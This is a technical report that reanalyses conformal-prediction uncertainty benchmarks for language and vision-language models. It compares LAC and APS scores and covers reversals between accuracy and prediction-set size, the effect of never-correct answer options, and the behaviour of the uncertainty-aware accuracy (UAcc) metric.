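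These are again averages over LAC and APS. *Mind the Gap* found that instruction tuning often makes letter probabilities much less calibrated, and very confident probabilities can enlarge APS sets even when the model's answers are no worse. Some of the increase in set size may come from this effect, though that is this report's inference.

Some model changes improved both accuracy and set size. Mixtral-8x7B is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its accuracy was 73.74%, against 64.14% for Mistral-7B, and its prediction sets averaged 2.03 options, against 2.43. Qwen-14B was slightly more accurate than Mixtral, at 74.00%, but its sets were slightly larger, at 2.17 options.

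### The four named reversals, score by score

Ye and colleagues name one pair of models on each of four tasks to show that a model can be much more accurate than another and still have larger prediction sets. The more accurate model comes first in each row and in each pair of numbers. "About" marks an APS figure calculated here from the average and the LAC figure.

| Models and task | Accuracy | Set size, average | LAC | APS |
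|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-7B, MPT-7B (dialogue) | 43.72%, 24.38% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.71, about 3.56 |
| Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B (MMLU) | 55.21%, 45.60% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 3.70, 3.35 |
| Qwen-14B, Yi-6B (HellaSwag) | 91.00%, 76.50% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 3.03, 2.22 |
| InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B (summarisation) | 34.38%, 24.69% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 4.51, about 3.91 |

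Under LAC, only the summarisation pair is still reversed. In the other three pairs, the more accurate model has the smaller sets. The difference is large on HellaSwag, where Qwen-14B's sets average 1.01 options, so they almost always contain a single answer, while Yi-6B's average 1.53.

Under APS, Qwen-14B's sets have 0.81 more options on average than Yi-6B's, but they also miss far fewer correct answers. They contain the right answer 99.19% of the time, compared with 94.86% for Yi-6B's, although the target for both is 90%. Including the right answer more often generally requires larger sets, so the difference in size doesn't show that Qwen-14B is less certain.

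Coverage explains part of the MMLU reversal in the same way. Qwen-7B's APS sets cover 95.04% of questions and Llama-2-7B's cover 92.33%. Under LAC, where coverage is nearly equal (90.54% and 90.42%), Qwen-7B has the smaller sets.

A difference in coverage doesn't explain the dialogue reversal, because InternLM-7B and MPT-7B have almost the same coverage under both scores, always between 90% and 91%. But the averaged gap is only 0.04 options. The random choice of calibration questions can shift a model's coverage by about 0.4 percentage points, which changes the average set size by about 0.02 options for a model close to guessing. The gap is twice that and has no error bars, so it is weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

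The dialogue pair supports a milder version of the claim, that accuracy can improve a lot while set size barely changes. InternLM-7B's accuracy is 19 percentage points higher than that of MPT-7B, which does no better than guessing, but its LAC sets are only 0.08 options smaller. This is more convincing evidence for the milder claim than the reversal is.

### Averaging the two scores

Ye and colleagues averaged the results from LAC and APS partly because a ranking based on one score would depend on which score they chose. Both scores meet the coverage requirement but can rank models very differently. On HellaSwag, Qwen-14B has the smallest sets of the 11 models under LAC but only the sixth smallest under APS. Ye and colleagues also note that APS is meant to correct LAC's uneven coverage of easy and hard questions.

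Ye and colleagues give a further reason for averaging LAC and APS set sizes, based on a test in which they varied the softmax temperature of the Llama-2 models from 0.2 to 2. LAC set sizes stayed fairly stable. APS sets were large at low temperatures, where the probabilities are overconfident, and small at high temperatures, where the probabilities are nearly equal. Ye and colleagues consider the large sets an appropriate penalty for overconfidence but the small sets a fault, and conclude that averaging with LAC gives a more robust estimate.

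Averaging LAC and APS doesn't help here, because their errors aren't in opposite directions and so don't cancel. LAC coverage stays close to the 90% target, between 88.48% and 91.57% for every model and task. APS coverage ranges from 89.12% to 99.19% and mostly misses the target by being too high. LAC has no matching shortfall, so the average keeps half of the excess. The temperature test also suggests a problem with the score. Temperature doesn't affect accuracy, so a score that changes a lot with it is partly measuring how spread out the logits are.

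The excess coverage also tends to be larger for more accurate models. Averaged over the tasks, APS coverage is 95.21% for Qwen-14B, the most accurate model, and 90.08% and 90.17% for MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, the two least accurate. Over all 11 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and APS coverage is 0.91. APS therefore adds the most surplus options to the sets of the best models, which would create reversals. Very confident correct answers raise the APS threshold, and accurate models give more of them.

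There are 26 reversals among the 275 pairs under LAC and 56 under APS. The difference is largest on reading comprehension, where LAC ranks all 11 models in the same order as accuracy, while APS reverses 14 of the 55 pairs.

The gap between the scores also appears in Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, which Azad and colleagues tested on questions with images. On ScienceQA, where its accuracy was 83.4%, its sets averaged 1.3 options under LAC and 2.7 under APS. On the much harder MMMU-Pro, where its accuracy was 34.0%, the averages were 7.2 and 7.5. As with the 2023 models, the gap was much larger where the model was more accurate.

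Someone who needs hard questions covered as reliably as easy ones has good reason to prefer an adaptive score to LAC, and the randomised version of APS would be one with less excess coverage. But comparing certainty between models requires roughly equal coverage, and in this benchmark only the LAC results meet that requirement.

### Removing the never-correct options

Only the summarisation pair still shows a reversal under LAC. Oddly, InternLM-7B's sets average 4.43 options there, so many of them must include "I don't know" or "None of the above".

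Ye and colleagues added the options "I don't know" and "None of the above" to make the tasks harder and to measure uncertainty more precisely. They argue that the options do no harm because models rarely choose them. InternLM-7B chose "I don't know" on 2.71% of summarisation questions and "None of the above" on 1.61%. For most models and tasks, both rates are below 1%.

But how often an option ranks first is a poor guide to how often it enters a prediction set, since a set can also contain lower-ranked options. In the paper's worked example, a question about what may cause muscle fatigue during repeated sprints, the correct answer is A, a build-up of inorganic phosphate. Under LAC, Yi-34B's prediction set is A alone with all three prompts. Under APS, it is A, B and D with the base prompt; A and "None of the above" with the shared instruction; and A and "I don't know" with the task-specific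 one. "None of the above" can't be right if A is, so a set containing both is hard to read as a shortlist of answers.

Ye and colleagues also computed set sizes without the two extra options, averaged over LAC and APS as before. The more accurate model again comes first:

| Models and task | Six options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM-7B, MPT-7B (dialogue) | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B (MMLU) | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.78, 3.45 |
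| Qwen-14B, Yi-6B (HellaSwag) | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B (summarisation) | 4.47, 3.92 | 3.69, 3.77 |

With four options, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in every pair. On dialogue and MMLU, the new gaps are more than 0.6 options, roughly ten times the size of the original reversals. On summarisation, a clear reversal of 0.55 options becomes a gap of only 0.08 in the other direction, so the two models' set sizes are better described as nearly equal.

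Four of the five cases in which a larger model had larger sets than its smaller relative also disappear. The remaining case is on reading comprehension, where Qwen-72B's sets average 1.52 options and Qwen-14B's average 1.41. APS is probably responsible for this difference. Both models have accuracies above 91%, and with six options Qwen-14B's LAC sets average 1.00, the smallest possible average, while Qwen-72B's are likely to be close to 1 as well.

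Ye and colleagues describe the set sizes with and without the extra options as "relatively consistent". Sets are usually large in both versions or small in both, but their sizes change too much for close comparisons. Yi-6B's average falls by 0.47 options, from 2.36 to 1.89, and Llama-2-7B's rises by 0.09, from 3.09 to 3.18. Yi-6B's change is larger than the gap in set size in three of the four named reversals, and Llama-2-7B's is larger than the gap in two.

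The paper also argues that the extra options help distinguish between models. Without them, Llama-2-70B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-6B all have an average set size of 1.89. With them, the averages are 2.16, 2.15 and 2.36. But a difference between models is useful only if it reflects something worth knowing, and this one mostly reflects how much probability Yi-6B gives to two options that are never correct.

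Yi-6B chose "I don't know" on 5.88% of MMLU questions and 5.71% of dialogue questions, the highest rates of any model. Giving some probability to this option may express honest doubt, so one could defend the model's larger sets as a fair measure of its uncertainty. But the procedure treats "I don't know" like any wrong answer. It counts a set of A and "I don't know" as two options, the same as a set of A and B, although the first leaves only one candidate answer. The defence based on honest doubt does not apply to "None of the above", which is false on these questions.

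### Why some sets grow with fewer options

Removing answer options made the weakest models' prediction sets larger, though it should have made them smaller. MPT-7B's average set size rose from 3.57 options to 3.74, and Falcon-40B's rose from 3.48 to 3.55. Ye and colleagues note the pattern and associate it with weak performance, but do not explain how it arises.

A likely explanation, inferred here, is the way APS scores options. The lowest-ranked option's score is the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1 apart from rounding. A model that guesses among four options ranks the correct one last on about 25% of questions. More than a tenth of its calibration scores therefore equal 1, so the threshold is about 1 and its sets contain nearly all four options, although a guesser needs only 3.6 on average for 90% coverage. With six options, the ones that are never correct often rank last.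 When they do, the correct option's score stays below 1, and the threshold can be low enough to exclude some options.

The four-option figures may therefore overstate set sizes for the weakest models. This does not undermine the result for the HellaSwag pair, because both models perform well above guessing. But the four-option gap of 0.08 between InternLM-7B and Falcon-7B on summarisation could be a side effect of APS. LAC results with four options would show whether it is, but Ye and colleagues publish only the average of the LAC and APS results for this test.

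### The reversals that remain

The same counts can be made for all the pairs, and they show where reversals are concentrated. Each task has 55 pairs.

| Set sizes used | MMLU | Reading | HellaSwag | Dialogue | Summarisation | Total of 275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of LAC and APS | 7 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 34 |
| LAC only | 8 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 26 |
| APS only | 11 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 56 |
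| Average, four options | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

The last row uses accuracies from the six-option questions, the only ones Ye and colleagues report, which could slightly inflate its values. Yi-6B is the less accurate model in both of the remaining MMLU reversals, and it might well overtake the other model in each pair if it couldn't answer "I don't know".

Ten pairs are reversed in all four rows. Seven of them involve accuracy gaps of less than four percentage points, small enough that the two models are close to equal. In the other three, the model with the lower accuracy and the smaller sets is always Qwen-7B, and the task is always summarisation:

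| Model compared with Qwen-7B | Its accuracy | LAC | Average, six options | Average, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.60% | 3.45 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 42.15% | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.23 |
| Gemma-7B | 40.80% | 3.17 | 3.11 | 2.96 |
| *Qwen-7B itself* | 32.53% | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.84 |

The pair with the widest accuracy gap is Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. Llama-2-7B is 13 percentage points more accurate, yet its sets average 3.30 options against Qwen-7B's 2.92. That accuracy gap is wider than in two of the four reversals that Ye and colleagues name. The reversal holds under both LAC (3.45 against 2.93) and APS (3.15 against 2.91). Unequal coverage explains little of the difference in set size, since under LAC the two models cover 89.85% and 90.00% of questions.

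Most of this gap, however, comes from the never-correct options. Without them, Llama-2-7B's average set size falls to 2.93 and Qwen-7B's to 2.84, a difference of 0.09. The comparison between DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-7B depends less on these options. DeepSeek-7B is almost ten points more accurate than Qwen-7B, yet its sets are larger by 0.16 options when the never-correct options are included and by 0.39 when they are not.

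A possible explanation is where the model ranks the correct summary when it doesn't rank it first. If set size depended only on ranks, and the correct option were equally likely to come second, third or fourth on the questions the model got wrong, a model with Qwen-7B's accuracy would need an average of 3.56 options per set. If the correct option always came second on those questions, it would need 1.85. Qwen-7B's LAC sets average 2.93 options, between the two, so it may often rank the correct summary second or third and seldom fourth.

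The design of Ye and colleagues' task makes this plausible. Two of the four real options are summaries of other articles, which a model can rule out by topic alone. Telling the accurate summary from the one with made-up content is much harder. A model that often recognises the topic but tends to prefer the made-up summary would have low accuracy and fairly small sets, much like the hypothetical Model B.

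This explanation is an inference from published averages. Qwen-7B might instead be better at separating easy questions from hard ones, which also makes sets smaller at a given accuracy. Counting how often each model ranks the correct summary first, second, third and fourth would distinguish the two explanations. Ye and colleagues have released their data and the code for extracting the logits, so anyone able to run these models could do this count.

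## Later studies of accuracy and set size

Set size can be related to accuracy across questions, subjects and models. A model may be wrong more often on the questions and in the subjects where its sets are larger. Neither pattern guarantees that a model with larger sets is less accurate than a model with smaller ones, which is the comparison that matters for reversals. Other studies find a strong relationship across questions and subjects, but results across models vary a lot.

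### Between questions

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested one model, Meta's LLaMA-13B, on 16 MMLU subjects. Each prompt had one solved example, written by GPT-4. They ran every question ten times, with a different example each time, and averaged each of the four options' probabilities across the runs. They built LAC sets at an error rate of 10%, using half of each subject's questions for calibration, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

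In every subject, accuracy fell as the sets grew. In most subjects, the model answered close to 90% of questions correctly when its set had one option. In Ye and colleagues' test, InternLM-7B answered only about 80% correctly when its LAC set had one option.

Any model that tends to be right more often when its top probability is higher should show some relationship between accuracy and set size. The relationship is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check, as Kumar and colleagues suggest.

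A different way of grouping questions gives a weaker pattern. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. They divided questions by whether Llama-3.1-8B could answer them without documents, then measured accuracy and set size (the average of LAC and APS) with documents added. With the simplest retrieval method, the results for general-knowledge questions (CRAG) and health claims (HealthVer) were:

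| | Accuracy, already right | Accuracy, previously wrong | Set size, already right | Set size, previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 82% | 50% | 2.08 | 2.55 |
| HealthVer | 88% | 27% | 2.59 | 2.69 |

The HealthVer sets barely differ in size despite a 61-point gap in accuracy, but this isn't necessarily a failure of set size. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right on every question, and all its sets are the same size. Dividing the questions by whether the model happened to be right would give one group with 100% accuracy and another with 0%, with identical set sizes. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping questions by set size and then measuring accuracy.

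### Between subjects

LLaMA-13B's average set size varied widely between subjects. These are eight of the 16:

| Subject | Set size, 10% error rate | Set size, 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Public relations | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Management | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
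| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Kumar and colleagues report that sets were generally larger in subjects where accuracy was lower, but they give no correlation coefficient. A guesser would need 3.6 options at the first error rate and 3.2 at the second, so the model's sets in college chemistry and formal logic were no better than a guesser's.

Coverage met the target in every subject, though it was slightly lower in marketing (91%) than in management (94%). In marketing, raising coverage from 81% to 91% added 0.8 options to the average prediction set, so the three-point difference in coverage would explain only about 0.2 of the 0.7-option gap in set size between the two subjects.

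Marketing had the smallest prediction sets but the least reliable probabilities. Expected calibration error ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing.

Azad and colleagues' results for 16 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show the same pattern on a larger scale. Three of their datasets have up to six options per question. The models averaged 67% accuracy and a LAC set size of 2.1 on school science diagrams (AI2D), 46% and 4.0 on medical exam questions with clinical images (WorldMedQAV), and 25% and 4.5 on visual mathematics problems (MathVision). These averages were calculated for this report. Set sizes on the other datasets aren't directly comparable because those datasets have different numbers of options.

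Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another. Coverage was only about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, but it stayed closer to 90% for related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

The drop in coverage is in the expected direction, but one pair of subjects is weak evidence. If both subjects had 100 questions, the smallest number in the study, chance differences in the questions would give coverage a standard deviation of about four percentage points (calculated here). The 16 subjects allow 240 ways to calibrate on one and test on another, so a few pairs would have coverage well below 90% by chance.

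Azad and colleagues ran a similar test between datasets, using APS. Coverage averaged 93.5% when calibration and test questions came from the same dataset and 92.8% when they didn't, which they describe as strong generalisation. However, coverage was lower for some pairs of datasets. It was 83% when they calibrated on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, and tested on the easier MMMU. The published results also probably contain an error, because the coverage figures for MMMU and WorldMedQAV are identical for all six calibration datasets.

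### Between models that read images

Two studies of vision-language models reach nearly opposite conclusions. Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, adapted Ye and colleagues' method to five datasets of questions about images. They kept the two never-correct options and the averaging of LAC and APS, but put no solved examples in the prompts. Their main comparison has ten models:

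| Model | Accuracy | Set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 72.85% | 2.36 | 94.15% |
| Monkey-Chat | 71.26% | 2.93 | 93.56% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 70.78% | 2.41 | 93.52% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL | 70.07% | 2.69 | 92.60% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 68.19% | 2.57 | 93.57% |
| CogAgent-VQA | 67.34% | 2.52 | 93.26% |
| MobileVLMV2-7B | 67.02% | 2.79 | 93.61% |
| MoE-LLaVA-Phi2-2.7B | 66.95% | 2.55 | 93.36% |
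| mPLUG-Owl2 | 65.58% | 2.65 | 93.64% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 62.74% | 3.07 | 91.56% |

Kostumov and colleagues conclude that accuracy and uncertainty are "not aligned". Monkey-Chat, for example, has the second-highest accuracy but the ninth-smallest sets. When pairs of models are compared on each of the five datasets, the more accurate model has the larger sets in 56 of 225 comparisons (counted for this report), or about one in four. The proportion in Ye and colleagues' main comparison was one in eight.

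Their clearest example is on AI2D, where Monkey-Chat was 12 points more accurate than MoE-LLaVA-Phi2-2.7B but had larger sets, with 3.19 options against 2.92. Coverage differed slightly, at 94.1% and 93.3%. More importantly, the set sizes and coverage rates are averages over the two scores, LAC and APS. If LAC coverage was near 90%, as in the other studies, APS coverage must have been between about 93% and 98%. Three of Ye and colleagues' four named reversals disappeared under LAC alone, and we can't tell from the averages whether this one would too. The never-correct options may also contribute, since some models chose them unusually often on one dataset that tests counting in unusual images.

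Kostumov and colleagues also found that ECE was unrelated to set size. Qwen-VL-Chat had the largest sets but the lowest ECE, 3.52%. They take this as a reason not to use ECE for measuring uncertainty, but that doesn't follow, because Qwen-VL-Chat was also the least accurate model. A model that is often wrong and gives suitably low probabilities to its answers should have large sets and a low ECE.

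Azad and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that more certain models are more accurate. They tested newer models on six datasets, using LAC, APS and a margin score. Every model's average coverage across the datasets was between 89.2% and 91.8% under LAC, and between 91.2% and 95.5% under APS. The correlation between accuracy and set size was −0.96 under LAC and −0.75 under APS. Of the 120 pairs of models, four were reversals under LAC and 17 under APS. The correlations and reversal counts are calculated here from the published averages, which are rounded to one decimal place.

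The results for the margin score are harder to interpret. The published formula is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is the same for every option on a question, so a set built from it would contain all the options or none. Azad and colleagues must have used a different formula, because they report margin sets averaging 1.0 options with 92% coverage for one model.

### The spread of accuracies

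Part of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers chose. The correlation between accuracy and set size tends to be weaker when all the models are about equally accurate, because small differences due to prompts, scores and chance then matter more. The accuracies of Kostumov and colleagues' models are within about ten points of each other, while those of Azad and colleagues' models span 24 points and those of Ye and colleagues' span 49.

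| Models compared | Range of accuracy | Correlation with average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 11 models | 24.8% to 74.0% | −0.96 |
| Azad and colleagues, 16 models | 32.4% to 56.8% | −0.94 |
| Azad and colleagues, nine most accurate | 48.3% to 56.8% | −0.74 |
| Kostumov and colleagues, ten models | 62.7% to 72.9% | −0.54 |

These are Pearson correlations, calculated for this report from each model's average over the datasets. Limiting Azad and colleagues' models to those within ten points of the best moves the correlation about halfway to Kostumov and colleagues' figure. The remaining difference could come from the never-correct options, the choice of datasets or real differences between the models. The correlations are also imprecise because each is based on nine or ten models.

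Comparisons within a narrow range of accuracy matter more when choosing between models, because accuracy alone is enough to choose between a model with 30% accuracy and one with 70%. Among models within a few points of each other, set size adds more information beyond accuracy, but it also depends more on the details of the method.

Even when models have similar coverage, how their set sizes compare can depend on the target error rate. Yuanchang Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, sampled 20 answers per MMLU question and applied the LAC score to the frequencies. At a target error rate of 10%, the actual error rates were between 8.8% and 9.1% for all seven models, and the sets of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both averaged 1.98 options. At a target of 30%, Qwen's sets averaged 1.07 options and Llama's averaged 1.16.

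### Reversals that depend on the score

Azad and colleagues write that larger models in each family consistently produce smaller prediction sets, citing the 72-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 VL as an example. Their results support this only under LAC. Each table cell gives the larger model first.

| Dataset | Accuracy | LAC | APS | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.9%, 40.6% | 3.0, 3.1 | 3.8, 3.3 | 95.8%, 94.1% |
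| MMMU-Pro | 25.6%, 18.7% | 7.9, 8.6 | 8.0, 8.5 | 93.1%, 90.7% |
| ScienceQA | 79.0%, 65.0% | 1.6, 1.9 | 3.2, 2.5 | 98.9%, 97.0% |
| AI2D | 73.7%, 65.9% | 1.8, 2.0 | 4.2, 3.4 | 98.7%, 97.8% |
| MathVision | 37.9%, 27.4% | 3.8, 4.3 | 3.9, 4.3 | 88.9%, 87.9% |
| WorldMedQAV | 63.8%, 40.6% | 3.8, 4.1 | 4.8, 4.1 | 96.3%, 92.7% |

The larger model has smaller sets than the smaller model on all six datasets under LAC, but larger sets on four of them under APS. On MMMU, the difference under APS is enough to give the larger model a larger average set size over the three scores, at 3.5 options compared with 3.3. The larger model's APS coverage is also higher on every dataset. This is the same problem as in Ye and colleagues' results, but in models released more than a year later.

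Some reversals hold under LAC. The clearest is on the medical questions in WorldMedQAV, where Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 53.0% and InternVL3 2B had 40.6%. Gemma's LAC sets averaged 4.0 options and covered 90.0% of questions, while InternVL's averaged 3.8 and covered 94.9%. InternVL's sets were smaller despite their higher coverage, so equal coverage would widen the gap in set size.

Entropy ranks these two models the other way, at 0.09 for Gemma and 1.07 for InternVL. Gemma put nearly all its probability on one option on almost every question, yet only 53% of its answers were right. It must therefore have been about as confident in many of its wrong answers as in its right ones, which tends to enlarge LAC sets. Such low entropy at that accuracy indicates severe overconfidence, although Azad and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of good calibration.

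A weaker version of the pattern appears in larger models from the same families. Gemma 3 27B was 8 points more accurate than InternVL3 8B on these questions, but its LAC sets averaged 3.8 options against 3.5, with coverage of 92.8% and 91.9%. However, Azad and colleagues added neutral options such as "I don't know" to some questions, which could explain part of both gaps if Gemma gave those options more probability than InternVL did.

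### Retrieval-augmented models

Nguyen and colleagues kept the language model mostly fixed and varied how it received documents. They turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions, using Gemini to write plausible wrong answers for some of them, and compared eight retrieval methods against a baseline without retrieval. Set sizes are again averaged over LAC and APS. Coverage ranged from 86% to 100%, partly because some datasets are small, including one with only 81 calibration questions.

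The reported correlation between a method's average accuracy and its average set size is −0.76, but this depends heavily on two methods. FiD, the only method that uses an older, weaker model instead of Llama, has the lowest accuracy and the largest sets. Without FiD, the correlation is only −0.33. REPLUG has good accuracy but very large sets, and without REPLUG the correlation is −0.99 (calculated here from the averages over the eight datasets).

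REPLUG runs the model separately on each retrieved document and averages the resulting probabilities. On CRAG, it raised accuracy from 55% without retrieval to 67%, but it also increased the average prediction-set size from 2.61 to 3.72 options. Coverage was 90% in both cases.

However, REPLUG's sets are too large for its ranking of the options to be a plausible explanation. CRAG's printed example has four options. If the correct one ranked last every time REPLUG was wrong, which is the worst case, sets based on ranks alone would need

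$$3 + \frac{0.90-0.67}{1-0.67} \approx 3.70$$

options on average. REPLUG's sets were about that large. A method that is right two-thirds of the time is unlikely to put the correct answer last whenever it is wrong, so most of the excess probably comes from how LAC and APS handle the averaged probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues attribute REPLUG's large sets to underconfidence, but underconfidence that is similar on all questions wouldn't enlarge LAC sets much.

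On the health claims in HealthVer, retrieval changed accuracy more than set size. The simplest retrieval method raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, while average set size went from 2.62 to 2.65. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this method for healthcare, partly because they interpret the larger sets as a sign of caution. A difference of 0.03 options on 667 test questions is too small to support that interpretation. Each question has only three options, so a guesser would need sets averaging 2.7. Sets averaging 2.65 are therefore of little use as shortlists.

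When Nguyen and colleagues added irrelevant documents, accuracy and certainty mostly fell together, although they write that the two are no longer linked when retrieval is noisy. On a task that matches code changes to their descriptions, adding ten irrelevant documents lowered one method's accuracy from 82% to 22% and raised its set size from 2.19 to 4.45. On a fact-checking task, the same method's accuracy fell from 71% to 47% and its set size rose from 2.00 to 2.33.

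In another test, the model was given false information about its own earlier confidence. Without retrieval, its HealthVer sets shrank from 2.62 to 2.01 options and coverage fell from 90% to 72%, while accuracy stayed at 45%. Recalibrating with the altered prompts should have kept coverage near 90%, so the threshold probably came from the ordinary prompts. The sets were smaller because they left out the correct answer more often, so their size doesn't show that the model became more certain.

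## Uncertainty-aware accuracy and model rankings

When a more accurate model has larger prediction sets than a rival, choosing between them requires weighing accuracy against set size. The first version of the paper by Ye and colleagues, from January 2024, combined the two in a single score, uncertainty-aware accuracy (UAcc), and ranked ten models by it. This ranking was close to the ranking by accuracy. Where the two differed, the difference usually depended on the conformal score or on the order in which Ye and colleagues took their averages.

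### The formula

UAcc divides accuracy by set size and multiplies the result by the square root of the number of options, *K*:

$$\text{UAcc} = \frac{\text{Acc}}{\text{SS}}\sqrt{K}$$

The benchmark has six options per question, and the square root of six is about 2.45. A model with 60% accuracy and an average of two options per set gets 0.60 / 2 × 2.45, or 73.5%. With an average of three options per set, the same accuracy gives 49.0%.

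If empty sets are filled with the top option, as in this benchmark, set size is between 1 and *K*, so UAcc lies between accuracy divided by √*K* and accuracy multiplied by √*K*. It equals accuracy when set size is √*K*.

| Set size (six options) | 1 | 2 | 2.45 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAcc as a multiple of accuracy | 2.45 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

UAcc equals accuracy when the average set size is √6, or about 2.45, which is the geometric mean of the smallest and largest possible sizes, 1 and 6. Mistral-7B's average set size is close to this, at 2.43. Dividing its average accuracy of 64.14% by 2.43 and multiplying by √6 gives a UAcc of 64.7% (calculated here).

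A perfect model would get 245%, so UAcc isn't a proportion, though it looks like a percentage. A model that guesses among the four options that can be correct has 25% accuracy and an average set size of 3.6, so its UAcc is 17%. If empty sets were left empty, the average size could fall to about 0.9 at the usual error rate, and the maximum UAcc would rise to 272%.

### Effects on the rankings

For two models on the same task, the square root cancels:

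$$\frac{\text{UAcc}_1}{\text{UAcc}_2} = \frac{\text{Acc}_1}{\text{Acc}_2}\times\frac{\text{SS}_2}{\text{SS}_1}$$

UAcc widens a model's relative lead in accuracy if its prediction sets are smaller than its rival's and narrows it if they are larger. Ye and colleagues report an example of each, and a third case in which the models' order changes. The leads in this table are relative, so 64.25% is a lead of 11.6% over 57.57%, although the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

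| Task and models | Accuracy | Set size | Lead in accuracy | Lead in UAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 64.25%, 57.57% | 2.80, 3.20 | 11.6% | 28% |
| HellaSwag: InternLM-7B, DeepSeek-7B | 46.21%, 42.66% | 3.28, 3.06 | 8.32% | 0.96% |
| Summarisation: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B | 62.16%, 60.05% | 2.40, 2.24 | 3.5% | −2.7% |

The two leads in the last row are calculated here from the published scores. Llama-2-13B passes Mistral-7B because its sets are 7% smaller, which outweighs its 3.5% deficit in accuracy.

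UAcc can reorder two models only if the less accurate one has smaller sets and the relative difference in set size exceeds the relative difference in accuracy. Few reversals, where the more accurate model has larger sets, meet the second condition. On dialogue, InternLM-7B's sets are 1% larger than MPT-7B's, but its accuracy is 79% higher, so it stays far ahead under UAcc. None of the four pairs that Ye and colleagues name as reversals changes order under UAcc.

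The same check can be made for all 275 comparisons between the 11 models in the later version of the benchmark. With LAC set sizes, 26 pairs are reversals, but UAcc changes the order of only seven, and the models in those seven are at most 3.5 percentage points apart in accuracy. With APS, it changes the order of about 19 pairs, including one in which the models are 17 points apart. Averaging the two UAcc values, as Ye and colleagues did, leaves about ten changes, all between models less than three points apart. (These counts are calculated here from rounded set sizes, so a few near-ties could go either way.)

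The swap on summarisation is one of those that depend on the conformal score. The first version of the paper gives UAcc separately for each:

| Summarisation | LAC | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71.22% | 57.28% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.66% | 62.38% |

Mistral-7B stays ahead of Llama-2-13B under LAC and falls behind only under APS. Its APS sets are larger than Llama-2-13B's, but they also cover more questions (93.24% against 91.18%). Mistral-7B therefore falls behind partly because APS tends to cover too much.

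The wording of the prompt can change scores by more than the gap between these two models. Ye and colleagues compared the four larger models across prompts on this task. Between the best and worst prompts, UAcc differs by 7% for Llama-2-70B, 8% for DeepSeek-67B, 9% for Yi-34B and 13% for Qwen-72B (calculated here), while accuracy differs by only 2% to 7%. UAcc varies more because a prompt that lowers a model's accuracy often also enlarges its prediction sets. Even after averaging over prompts, a lead of 3% is weak evidence that one model is better, and a lead of 0.96% is effectively a tie.

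When Ye and colleagues averaged UAcc over the five tasks, only one adjacent pair of the ten models changed places. Qwen-7B moved ahead of Llama-2-13B, although its average accuracy is half a point lower. This swap also depends on the method:

| | Qwen-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.87% | 60.42% |
| UAcc with LAC | 79.66% | 68.82% |
| UAcc with APS | 49.03% | 53.32% |
| Mean of the two | 64.3% | 61.1% |
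| UAcc with all tasks pooled | 56.12% | 56.68% |
| Average accuracy divided by average set size, times √6 | 55.8% | 57.8% |

The mean and the last row are calculated here. With the tasks pooled under one shared threshold, Llama-2-13B leads again, by about 1%.

LAC produces the swap here, and most of the difference comes from reading comprehension. Qwen-7B's leads on HellaSwag and dialogue roughly offset its large deficit on summarisation, and the two models are almost level on MMLU. On reading comprehension, Qwen-7B's LAC sets average 1.21 options and Llama-2-13B's average 1.58, which gives UAcc scores of about 170% and 120%. Without that task, the LAC averages would be nearly equal, at 57% and 56% (calculated here).

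### The order of averaging

The two models swap ranks partly because UAcc divides by set size. Cutting a set from 1.58 to 1.21 options raises UAcc by 31%, while the same reduction from 3.58 to 3.21 raises it by 12%. Tasks on which sets are already close to one option therefore influence average UAcc the most.

The same problem arises when averaging LAC and APS within one task. Suppose two models have the same accuracy. The first has two options per set under both scores, and the second has one under LAC and three under APS, so both have an average set size of 2. But averaging their UAcc values under the two scores puts the second model a third higher than the first, because (1/1 + 1/3) / 2 is 0.67 and (1/2 + 1/2) / 2 is 0.50. The average of the two ratios is never lower than the ratio based on the average set size, and the gap widens as the difference between the two sizes grows.

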